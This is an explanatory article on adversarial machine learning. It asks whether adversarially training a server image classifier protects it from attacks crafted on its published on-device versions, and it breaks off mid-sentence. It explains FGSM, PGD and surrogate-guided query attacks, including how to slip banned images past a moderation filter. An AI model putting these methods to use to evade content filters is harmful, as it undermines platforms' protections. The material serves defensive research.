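# Whether adversarial training of a server model protects against transfer attacks that use derived on-device models

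## A server model, a published on-device model and the attacks between them

A photo-hosting company may run an image filter on its servers to block explicit pictures, and ship a smaller version in its phone app. The company uses the server model to decide which uploads to block. The on-device model saves bandwidth, works offline and lets users keep pictures private. Everyone who installs the app also receives the on-device model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output.

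*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) describes this arrangement from the attacker's side. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past the server extracts the small filter from the app, searches on their own machine for a slight change to the picture that makes the small filter pass it, and uploads the result. The company can limit uploads per account, ban suspicious accounts, or return only a yes or no, but none of these obstacles applies to the attacker's own copy of the filter. How often the server model repeats the small filter's mistake depends on how the company built the small filter, and with some methods it does so nearly every time.

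The most widely studied defence against such inputs is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. They normally use it to protect a model from attackers who have that same model. Here the attacker has the on-device model and wants to fool the server model. The provider trains both, so it can apply adversarial training to either model or both.

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which attackers unpack an app on one device to fool the same model on other people's devices. The unpacked model and the target are usually identical in that setting, whereas a server model usually differs from its on-device version, and the provider can partly control how much.

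### Adversarial examples and how attackers craft them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ that the model assigns to some other class, subject to

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The condition limits the change in each pixel value to $\varepsilon$, the budget. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, the common budget of 8/255 equals eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

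*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such a small change can matter. It starts with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a photograph, $n$ runs into the hundreds of thousands, so many imperceptible shifts add up to a large one even though the budget stays fixed. Neural networks are not linear, but according to the paper they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same attack to work.

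The trick needs a direction for each pixel, and the gradient supplies it. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size:

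$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel whose change exceeds the budget back to the budget's edge. Hong and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 and call the attack PGD-10. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it finds inputs with higher loss than FGSM does. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

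Both formulas require the target's parameters, $\theta$. An attacker who has them can apply the formulas directly, which makes the attack white-box. In the photo-filter case, the attacker can run a white-box attack on the phone's model but has to use one of two other methods to attack the server model.

In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an adversarial example on a model they hold, the surrogate, and submits it to the model they want to fool, the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) sets a strict condition that the attacker sends no queries to the target while crafting the example. The weakness of this method is that if following the surrogate's gradient produces a picture the target still classifies correctly, the attacker finds out only after submitting it.

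The other is the query attack, in which the attacker estimates the target's gradient from its outputs. The simplest version changes one pixel value, queries the target, records the change in loss, and repeats this for every value. This is impractical because an ImageNet photograph has about 270,000 values. A better version shifts the whole image slightly in a random direction, records the change in loss, and averages over a few dozen such directions. But in a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so each one gives very little information about it. Attacks of this kind typically take thousands of queries per image.

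A surrogate makes the probes less random. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, built a method called P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free) around this idea, and it is the query attack that Hong and colleagues use. It works in rounds:

1. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient at the current image, which costs no queries.
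2. With a handful of queries, the attacker estimates the cosine between that gradient and the target's true gradient, a figure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
3. If the cosine is negligible, the probes avoid the surrogate's direction. If it is moderate, each probe mixes the surrogate's direction with a random one, in a proportion that a formula fixes. If it is high enough, the attacker skips the probes and uses the surrogate's gradient as it stands.
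4. The attacker takes a PGD step with the resulting estimate and starts again.

For a picture of 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) and ten probes per round, the formula of Cheng and colleagues puts the threshold at a cosine of about 0.08 between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. A surrogate whose gradient is only slightly aligned with the target's can therefore be more useful than ten random probes, which helps to explain why a published relative of the server model is so useful to an attacker.

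P-RGF needs the target's loss, which in practice means its confidence scores. If the server returns only a label, the attacker has to use other methods, which usually need many more queries. Hong and colleagues give the attacker the scores to test their defence against a stronger opponent.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

Ordinary (standard) training looks for parameters that make the average loss on unaltered examples small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each example with the worst version of it that the budget allows:

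$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets represents an attack on the current model, and the minimum outside represents training. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current model, commonly for seven steps, then updates the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels. The developer then repeats the process with the next batch and the updated model. Seven attack steps require seven extra gradient computations per update, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. The objective includes only attacks on the model being trained, and doesn't measure whether examples crafted on that model would fool another.

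The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under a white-box attack. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack, and adversarial training nearly always lowers it. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack.

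Later methods have improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness but have not removed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with standard ones. The 98 that defend CIFAR-10 at 8/255 average 87.5% clean accuracy, about 7.6 points below standard models of the same or a closely related architecture. The gap was 7.9 points among exact architectural matches, so loose matching does not explain it. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, the gap was 8.5 points at 4/255. These averages include old and weak methods, but even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models, which average 93.7% clean accuracy, trail the best standard model by almost six points.

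Adversarial training is harder for small networks, which matters for models meant to run on phones. Mądry and colleagues found that networks with too little capacity could end up predicting the same class for every input when trained against PGD, even though standard training of the same networks worked. At a more realistic size, the method in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) brings an 18-layer network to about 83% clean and 51% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bunzel lists a closely related network with standard training at 93% clean accuracy.

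### How a provider makes the small model

Hong and colleagues examine six ways of producing an on-device model. Two of them, hand-designed and automatically designed compact networks, differ only in how the architecture is designed, so five descriptions cover all six.

Quantisation stores each parameter and intermediate value at lower precision, typically 8 bits instead of 32. This shrinks the model to a quarter of its size and lets it run on fast integer arithmetic. The quantised model needs no retraining and has the same architecture as the server model and, up to rounding, the same parameters.

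Pruning deletes the connections with the smallest weights. Hong and colleagues raised the deleted share in steps of 5% and stopped once accuracy fell by more than 4%, which left about half the connections in place. The remaining connections keep the server model's values, so a pruned model shares its architecture and many of its parameters. It is less certain how much of the server model's behaviour under attack the pruned model keeps. In a study of networks that decode brain signals, *AERIAL* (2026) found that 8-bit quantisation left the input gradients close to those of the original model, while stronger pruning disrupted them substantially.

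In knowledge distillation, the provider trains a new, smaller network (the student) to match both the correct labels and the server model's full output, including the probability it assigns to each wrong class. The student has its own parameters and may have quite a different architecture, but it shares the server model's training data and tends to give similar outputs.

Sub-network extraction requires the provider to train one large "once-for-all" network so that many smaller networks inside it work by themselves. To serve a particular phone, the provider picks a number of layers, a width and a filter size, and cuts out the matching sub-network. The sub-network takes its parameters from the large network and needs no further training.

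Finally, the provider can train a compact architecture from scratch. Examples include MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet, which were designed by hand, and NASNet, which was found by automated search. Such a model performs the same task as the server model and usually has the same training data, but its parameters and architecture are different. It is an on-device model but not a derived model, because derived models are only those produced by quantisation, pruning, distillation or extraction.

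The methods of deriving an on-device model that take the provider the least effort also keep it most similar to the server model. Hong and colleagues treat this as the central trade-off of the subject. Quantising a finished model, for example, takes almost no effort but gives the attacker a near-copy of the target.

### The two security games

The harm from publishing the on-device model can only be measured against not publishing it. Hong and colleagues set up this comparison as two games between a provider and an attacker.

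Game A has no on-device model. The provider trains the server model with its usual procedure, $\mathcal{T}_1$, and lets the attacker query it. The attacker draws an ordinary input, alters it within the perturbation budget, and wins if the server model misclassifies the result. The attacker's effort is measured by the number of queries used.

In Game B the provider trains the server model in exactly the same way, builds an on-device model with a second procedure $\mathcal{T}_2$, and gives the attacker that model with all its parameters. The attacker may do anything with it. Only the server model has to be fooled, and only queries to the server model count towards the cost, so a pure transfer attack costs nothing. The vulnerability increase is the difference in the attacker's chances:

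$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins Game B}] - \Pr[\text{attacker wins Game A}].$$

Hong and colleagues describe this as a difference in queries, but the formula compares success probabilities. They say they use query counts only where success rates are similar.

Meeting this definition is much easier for the provider than achieving general robustness. The server model may remain vulnerable to a determined attacker, so long as publishing the on-device model does not make it more vulnerable. They acknowledge that the vulnerability increase can therefore be near zero even for a defenceless server model, because an attacker who wins Game A almost every time can do little better in Game B.

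The written rules of Game A do not say whether the attacker may train surrogate models. Hong and colleagues argue that a provider could reduce the increase to exactly zero by training the on-device model on separate data, with a separate architecture and training set-up, because an attacker could have trained such a model without help. This argument holds only if the attacker in Game A may train surrogates. Their experiments therefore report two baselines, one for an attacker with no surrogate and one for an attacker with a newly trained surrogate. The choice of baseline greatly affects how dangerous a given on-device model appears. They reject separate training in any case, because it doubles the provider's work and tends to produce a less accurate small model.

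Two measurements stand in for the probabilities. For transfer attacks Hong and colleagues introduce the relative fooling rate (RFR). Let $A(S)$ be the server model's accuracy on a set of clean images, $A(S^o)$ its accuracy on versions crafted on the on-device model, and $A(S^s)$ its accuracy on versions crafted on the server model itself. Then

$$\mathrm{RFR} = \frac{A(S) - A(S^o)}{A(S) - A(S^s)} .$$

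Suppose the server model correctly classifies 90% of clean images, 50% of adversarial images crafted on the on-device model, and 10% of those crafted on the server model itself. The transfer attack lowers accuracy by 40 points and the white-box attack by 80, so the RFR is 40/80, or 0.5. An RFR of 1 means the on-device model is as useful to the attacker as the server model's own parameters. Because the denominator is the accuracy lost to the white-box attack, the same RFR corresponds to a smaller loss from the transfer attack when the server model is robust.

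For query attacks, they report the average number of queries and the fooling rate (FR), which is the share of attacks that succeed within 4,000 queries per image. Against a standard server model on CIFAR-10, the FR was 28% with no surrogate and 100% with a quantised copy. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses "fooling rate" differently, for the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target, which measures transfer without any queries.

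### Where adversarial training could go

Hong and colleagues consider three ways for the provider to use adversarial training. It can adversarially train only the server model and then make the on-device model from it, adversarially train only the on-device model, or adversarially train both.

Hardening only the server model is hard to separate from hardening both models when the on-device model is derived from the server model. Quantising an adversarially trained server model produces an on-device model with practically the same parameters, so a provider that meant to harden only the server has in effect published a hardened model too. The distinction is clearest when the on-device model has a compact architecture and is trained from scratch, because the provider then decides separately whether to use adversarial training for each model.

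Early results gave some reason to expect that adversarially training a server model would help protect it against transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with examples crafted on other copies of it. Accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0% on examples from a copy with standard training, but it fell to 64.2% on examples from an independently trained robust copy. The protection therefore depends heavily on the kind of surrogate the attacker has, and a provider that publishes an on-device model chooses that surrogate for the attacker.

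Hong and colleagues hold $\mathcal{T}_1$ fixed. They reason that the provider has tuned its server training for the highest quality it can reach, and that it would be unacceptable to degrade the server model just to ship a smaller one. Since adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, this rules out adversarially training the server model, either alone or together with the on-device model, and they present the robust server model as a "strawman solution". Adversarially training only the on-device model is allowed, because the provider may change $\mathcal{T}_2$ as it likes, although they also want the small model to remain accurate.

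This is an assumption about what providers value, and it will not hold for all of them. An explicit-image filter that loses eight points of accuracy lets through more banned pictures and blocks more innocent ones even when no one is attacking it, and most companies would not accept that loss. A provider whose filter faces constant, well-funded evasion might accept it, and could then consider all three placements.

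## What gradient size and gradient alignment predict

An attacker who has the on-device model uses its gradient to perturb an input and relies on the same perturbation raising the server model's loss. For small perturbations, the size of that increase depends on how steep the server model's loss is and how closely the two models' gradients align. Adversarial training mainly affects the steepness.

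### The loss that a transferred example adds

Write $L_s$ for the server model's loss and $L_o$ for the on-device model's. Close to an image $x$ a smooth loss is almost linear, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes the server's loss by about $\delta \cdot \nabla L_s$: each pixel's change times the slope at that pixel, added up. One FGSM step on the on-device model gives $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_o)$, and therefore

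$$L_s(x+\delta) - L_s(x) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, \nabla L_s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_o) \;\le\; \varepsilon \|\nabla L_s\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The attack reaches the upper limit when the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel, as they do when the on-device model is an exact copy. The middle expression is a product:

$$\text{added loss} \;\approx\; \varepsilon \times \underbrace{\|\nabla L_s\|_1}_{\text{size}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\nabla L_s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_o)}{\|\nabla L_s\|_1}}_{\text{alignment}} .$$

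Alignment runs from −1 to 1. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the equivalent result for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, where the alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

Suppose an image has three pixels and the attack has a budget of 0.1. A standard server model has the gradient (3, −2, 1), and the on-device model's gradient has the signs (+, −, −), so the two disagree on the third pixel. The transferred example adds 0.1 × (3 + 2 − 1) = 0.4 to the server's loss. A white-box attack would add 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6, so the alignment is 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

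Suppose the provider adversarially trains the server, which shrinks its gradient to (0.6, −0.4, 0.2), and publishes an exact copy. The transferred example now adds 0.12 to the server's loss, the most that a white-box attack could add. Alignment has risen from 0.67 to 1, but the added loss has fallen from 0.4 to 0.12. If the server misclassifies this image once its loss has risen by 0.3, the attack succeeds against the standard server and fails against the robust one, even though the robust server's attacker has a perfect surrogate. The RFR behaves similarly, although it counts misclassified images instead of adding up loss.

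Poor alignment can protect even better. If the published model had the signs (−, −, +), wrong only on the steepest pixel, the transferred example would add 0.1 × (−3 + 2 + 1) = 0 to the standard server's loss. Adversarial training makes the gradient five times smaller in this example, so a robust server with a published copy is better protected against transfer than a standard server only if the standard server's on-device model has an alignment above 0.2. But the standard server would still have its white-box limit of 0.6, and an attacker who sends queries could get close to it.

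The product does not include the size of the on-device model's gradient, because the attacker uses only the gradient's signs. If a provider made that gradient ten times smaller everywhere, the attacker would still compute the same perturbation. To first order, adversarially training the on-device model alone protects the server only if it turns that model's gradient away from the server's.

### Why adversarial training shrinks the gradient

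The link between adversarial training and gradient size comes from the same linear approximation. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, considered training on the average of the loss before an attack and the loss after it. A white-box attack adds about $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|_1$, so

$$\tfrac12\big(L(x) + L(x+\delta)\big) \;\approx\; L(x) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_1 .$$

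So for small budgets, adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The objective of Mądry and colleagues uses only the adversarial loss instead of averaging it with the clean loss, so the same expansion gives a penalty with the full weight $\varepsilon$.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient size tracked vulnerability closely in their experiments. Gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, so a provider should measure the server's gradients on images the server was not trained on. When they kept training after the training loss had stopped falling, test accuracy sometimes improved, but the gradients grew considerably. A provider that keeps training for the last few points of accuracy may therefore end up with a more fragile server.

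Vulnerability also depends on image size. The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues predicts that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that a network's typical weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows, so vulnerability grows only with the square root of that number, doubling when the number of pixel values quadruples. They proved this for untrained networks and still observed it after PGD training, although stronger regularisation weakened the effect.

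The provider can control alignment directly through how it makes the on-device model, but not through adversarial training. A quantised copy should have almost the same gradients as the server, whether or not the server is robust. The first-order account therefore predicts an RFR near 1 and a modest loss of accuracy for an adversarially trained server with a quantised copy.

### A floor under the server's accuracy

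The product above is an approximation, but one guarantee needs no approximation at all. Define the server's worst-case robust accuracy as

$$R = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{the server outputs } y \text{ on } x+\delta \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big].$$

If the server is correct on every point within the budget around an image $x$, it is correct on any $x'$ that an attack produces within that budget, whatever the method. The server therefore stays correct on every image that counts towards $R$, so its accuracy on the transferred examples cannot be lower than $R$.

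The proof does not use the surrogate, so it holds for a quantised copy, for a hundred surrogates together and for an attacker who also sends queries. It does depend on the budget, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who crops the picture, rotates it or changes pixels by more than $\varepsilon$. For a standard server the guarantee is usually useless, because $R$ is close to zero. *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Chen and Liu, 2023) uses the complementary quantity, the probability that some perturbation within a given radius changes the model's output. For a server that makes no mistakes on clean images, $R$ is one minus that probability.

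Nobody can compute $R$ for a large network by checking every perturbation, so developers measure robust accuracy with particular attacks. The same proof shows that the measured figure is at least $R$. The 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured under PGD therefore shows only that $R$ was at most 45.8%. A transferred example can succeed on an image where PGD failed, so accuracy under a transfer attack may fall below the measured figure, in which case the RFR exceeds 1.

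Demontis and colleagues found that attacks crafted on a surrogate did more damage than white-box attacks in some of their poisoning experiments, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. They report that others had found the same with altered test inputs. Their explanation is that a gradient attack on a jagged loss can stop at a poor local maximum, which an attack on a smoother surrogate may avoid. For a provider that publishes an on-device model, the sensible test is to attack the server both directly and through the published model, and to count an image as safe only if both attacks fail.

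A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a particular image. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the server classifies correctly and that have such a proof, would be a lower bound on $R$. It could be below $R$ because the method may fail to find a proof for an image that is safe. The provider can state certified accuracy as a guaranteed minimum, whereas measured robust accuracy could drop as soon as someone finds a better attack.

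### Tests on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the roles of gradient size and alignment on small problems. In one experiment, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, using 5,900 images for the target and 5,900 different ones for the surrogate, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. Regularisation limits how complicated a function the model can learn, for example by penalising large weights.

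For every learning method open to gradient-based attack, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Gradient size predicted vulnerability only within a method. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. A provider can therefore use gradient size to compare two versions of the same server architecture, but should not use it to rank a server against a quite different network.

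As the derivation predicts, alignment correlated significantly with the ratio of transferred error to white-box error across pairs of surrogate and target models. The main findings also held on a set of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app to hide it. Alignment is quick to compute because it requires only the two models' gradients, not an attack. An outside attacker cannot compute it for a hidden target, but the provider has both models and can check it before publishing the on-device model.

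The third quantity they studied is loss variance, which is how much a surrogate's loss at a given input changes after retraining on a fresh sample of similar data. If the variance is high, the attack may be exploiting a quirk of one training run that the target does not share. Strongly regularised surrogates had lower variance, and attacks made with them transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate training data.

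These results apply only partly to on-device models, because Demontis and colleagues shrank the gradients by regularisation rather than adversarial training and trained every surrogate separately from its target. A quantised or pruned model inherits the server model's quirks along with its parameters, so high variance should hamper an attacker who uses one much less than an attacker who uses a compact model trained from scratch.

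### Surrogate smoothness against gradient similarity

Even if the size of the on-device model's gradient cancels out, a smoother surrogate can help an attacker because real perturbations have a finite size. A direction that raises the loss at the original image is useful only if it still raises it some distance away, and it may not if the loss curves sharply.

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied model smoothness together with gradient alignment, which they call gradient similarity and measure by the cosine. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, which is the loss's curvature in its most curved direction. A smaller value means a smoother model.

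They also derived a lower bound on transfer. Let $\gamma_o$ and $\gamma_s$ be the error rates of the surrogate and the target on clean images, $\alpha$ an upper limit on the chance that the attack fails on the surrogate, $\varepsilon$ the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and $S$ the lowest cosine between the two gradients over all images. The corrected version of their proof gives

$$\Pr[\text{transfer}] \ge 1-\gamma_o-\gamma_s-\alpha-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-(1-\alpha)\big(c_o-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}\big)}{\varepsilon-c_s}.$$

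"Transfer" means that both models are right on the clean image and wrong on the altered one. The surrogate's smoothness enters through

$$c_o = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\ne y} L_o(x+\delta,y') - L_o(x,y) - \bar\sigma_o\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla L_o(x,y)\|_2},$$

where $\bar\sigma_o$ is the surrogate's greatest curvature on any image. The target's term $c_s$ has the same form, with a maximum over images and a plus sign before the curvature. Raising the similarity $S$ raises the bound, and so does smoothing the surrogate.

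The bound is weak in practice. If both models are perfect on clean images and the attack always fools the surrogate, the proof implies that $c_o$ is at most $\varepsilon$. If $c_s$ is also not negative, the right-hand side can be positive only when $\sqrt{2-2S}<1$, which requires a cosine above 0.5 on every image. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141 between separately trained CIFAR-10 networks of two different architectures. The bound does not guarantee any transfer for such a pair, although 71.4% of examples transferred between the same two architectures at 8/255 in their experiments. It might be informative for a near-copy, such as a quantised model. Because it is a lower limit on transfer, a low value does not show that the server is safe.

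Their experiments are more informative. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, and used them to attack four other architectures in each case. On ImageNette, with perturbations of up to 8/255, examples from a standard surrogate fooled the targets 18% to 43% of the time, and examples from a mildly adversarially trained surrogate fooled them 52% to 69% of the time. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where success against a VGG16 network rose from 71.4% to 82.7% but success against a DenseNet121 fell from 93.0% to 92.2%.

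More adversarial training undid the benefit. The clearest figures come from attacks with the ImageNette surrogates on three commercial image-recognition services. The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues report for untargeted attacks at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255.

| Surrogate's training | AWS, 8 / 16 | Baidu, 8 / 16 | Alibaba, 8 / 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 / 13.4 | 30.0 / 53.8 | 18.6 / 52.2 |
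| Adversarial, mild (Euclidean budget 1) | 9.6 / 24.0 | 38.2 / 60.4 | 35.0 / 82.6 |
| Adversarial, strong (Euclidean budget 5) | 7.8 / 16.0 | 22.2 / 53.4 | 15.6 / 60.0 |

At 8/255, the strongly trained surrogate did worse than the standard one on all three services. At 16/255, it did worse than the mildly trained surrogate but matched or beat the standard one.

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the different speeds at which the two properties change. As the training budget grows from zero, curvature drops steeply and then levels off, because the model is already smooth. Similarity to standard targets falls gradually throughout. A little adversarial training therefore gives the attacker a much smoother model that is only slightly less similar to the target, while further training reduces similarity and adds almost no smoothness. They are more tentative about why similarity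 falls, but suggest that adversarial training feeds the model inputs that lie away from natural images, so it fits different data from the target.

They support that hypothesis with data augmentation, which also changes the training data and mostly lowered similarity. The strongest setting of CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, cut transfer to VGG16 at 8/255 from 71.4% to 15.7%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model to keep a low loss when its weights shift slightly, raised transfer to 94.1%. Both methods improved the surrogate's clean accuracy. A provider could choose either one for its on-device model for that reason alone and unintentionally make the attacker's work much harder or much easier.

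Even the strongest training here is mild by the usual standards of defence. The largest training budget is a Euclidean length of 5, while changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 12. The two kinds of budget are not directly comparable, but adversarially training an on-device model at 8/255 would probably take it well past the point where robustness makes it a better surrogate for a standard server.

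The effect of similarity reverses when the server is robust. Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG16 networks that they had adversarially trained with a very small Euclidean budget of 0.05. Examples from standard surrogates fooled these networks 22.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for examples from surrogates with the same adversarial training. The average cosine similarity to a mildly robust target was also higher for a mildly robust surrogate (0.178) than for a standard one (0.131). Mądry and colleagues likewise found that their robust network lost far more accuracy to examples from a robust copy than to those from a standard one. A provider that hardens both models therefore benefits from the server's smaller gradient but loses some of that benefit because the two models' gradients are better aligned.

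Training a model on another model's outputs may also make it smoother. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reports that surrogates adjusted to agree with a second model had smaller gradients, most noticeably at inputs altered by PGD, and produced adversarial examples that transferred better. A distilled on-device model could therefore be a better surrogate than expected for a model with separate parameters.

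### Where first-order reasoning fails

The linear approximation omits curvature, which first enters through the term $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the server's loss. Doubling the budget doubles the linear term and quadruples this one, so the approximation stops being useful once the budget is large enough. This happens at a smaller budget when the loss is sharply curved.

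Zhang and colleagues saw this shift when they measured correlations across surrogates. Against a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the correlation between similarity and attack success from 0.91 to 0.76 and raised the correlation between smoothness and success from 0.54 to 0.75. Together, the two properties accounted for 88% to 91% of the variation in success against that target, depending on the budget, but only 69% to 75% against one of the ImageNette targets.

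A server model can also have a small gradient at the original image but a steep loss just beside it. The formula would then predict almost no damage, and a white-box attack that starts at the original image might cause none. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers broke defences of this kind with approximate gradients. A published model with a smoother loss could provide such a gradient. A small gradient on clean images is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the server model has also withstood many-step attacks that do not depend on its own gradient.

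Chen and Liu question whether models need to be similar for adversarial examples to transfer between them. They observe that examples crafted on an inaccurate model fool accurate ones fairly often, even though the inaccurate model presumably draws its class boundaries in different places. In their theory, a classifier multiplies two functions, one that separates the classes and one that expresses how near an input lies to the surface that natural images occupy. In the two-class case they analyse, the second function turns negative beyond a certain distance from that surface, which flips the prediction. Two models that have learned a similar surface can therefore fail on the same inputs even if they separate the classes differently. The proofs cover only this idealised family of classifiers. If real networks behave similarly, a compact model trained from scratch on the server's data would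 still give an attacker some transferable examples, however poorly its gradients aligned with the server's.

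## The direct experiment on where adversarial training is applied

In December 2022, Hong and colleagues tested adversarial training on a server model and the on-device models derived from it. The tests are a small part of their paper, which covers 19 networks, and they used them mainly to rule out an obvious idea before proposing their own defence. They conclude that adversarially training the server model "cannot reduce" its vulnerability to transfer attacks. Their results support this for a quantised on-device model, support it less well for a pruned one, and contradict it for a distilled one.

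### Networks, training and attacks

The server model is a ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues trained the robust version on adversarial examples from seven-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They attacked each server model on 1,000 test images using FGSM, PGD-10 and P-RGF. The first two were pure transfer attacks, while P-RGF, the query attack guided by a surrogate, was limited to 4,000 queries per image.

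A sample of 1,000 images is enough to detect large effects but not small ones. If a white-box attack lowers the server model's accuracy by 40 points, a difference of 0.01 in RFR amounts to four images.

The table shows the RFR under PGD-10 for five on-device models, first with a standard server model and then with a robust one. An RFR of 1 means the transfer attack does as much damage as a white-box attack.

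| On-device model | Standard server | Robust server | How the on-device model was made in the robust-server test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 1.00 | 1.00 | from the robust server |
| Pruned | 1.00 | 0.80 | from the robust server |
| Distilled (ResNet18) | 0.70 | 0.05 | from the robust server |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.61 | from scratch, with adversarial training |
| SqueezeNet | 0.45 | 0.62 | from scratch, with adversarial training |

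The last column is needed to interpret the bottom two rows, which show what happens when a provider adversarially trains both models. MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet are compact architectures that take nothing from the server model, so they become robust only if the provider adversarially trains them too, as Hong and colleagues did. Because the paper's appendix numbers its scenarios inconsistently, a reader could mistake all five rows for tests of a robust server model alone.

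### Derived models of a robust server

The quantised model has an RFR of 1.00 in both columns, as the first-order account predicts for a near-copy. This supports the authors' conclusion that quantising a robust server model still gives the attacker a surrogate as good as the server's own parameters. But the attack may fool far fewer images even if the RFR is unchanged, because a white-box attack does less damage to a robust server.

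For the pruned model, the RFR fell from 1.00 to 0.80. The attacker still does four-fifths of the damage that a white-box attack would do, but with 1,000 images a drop of that size is unlikely to be sampling noise. The cause is less clear. Pruning alone does not explain the drop, because removing about half the connections left transfer from the standard ResNet50 intact. In networks that decode brain signals, *AERIAL* found that removing half the connections weakened transfer in both directions between the full and pruned models, even though the pruned model kept its clean accuracy and did no better or worse under direct attack. Removing 30% made little difference, and removing 70% reduced accuracy almost to chance. The effect of pruning on transfer evidently varies with the network and the task, and a test of one pruned copy of one robust server model cannot show how much of the drop would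 recur elsewhere.

The conclusion does not hold for the distilled model. Examples crafted on the ResNet18 student did 70% as much damage as a white-box attack against the standard server model, but only 5% when the server model was robust and the examples were crafted on that server's student. This drop is the largest change in the table. A provider that adversarially trained its server model and distilled its on-device model instead of quantising it would have had almost complete protection against PGD-10 transfer from the published model.

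A likely reason is that the student did not take on its teacher's robustness and so behaved like a standard surrogate. Earlier results on robust targets make 0.05 a plausible figure for such a surrogate. The accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured on their robust CIFAR-10 network convert to the following RFR for examples from a copy with standard training:

$$\frac{87.3-86.0}{87.3-45.8} \approx 0.03 .$$

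For examples from a separately trained robust copy, the RFR is

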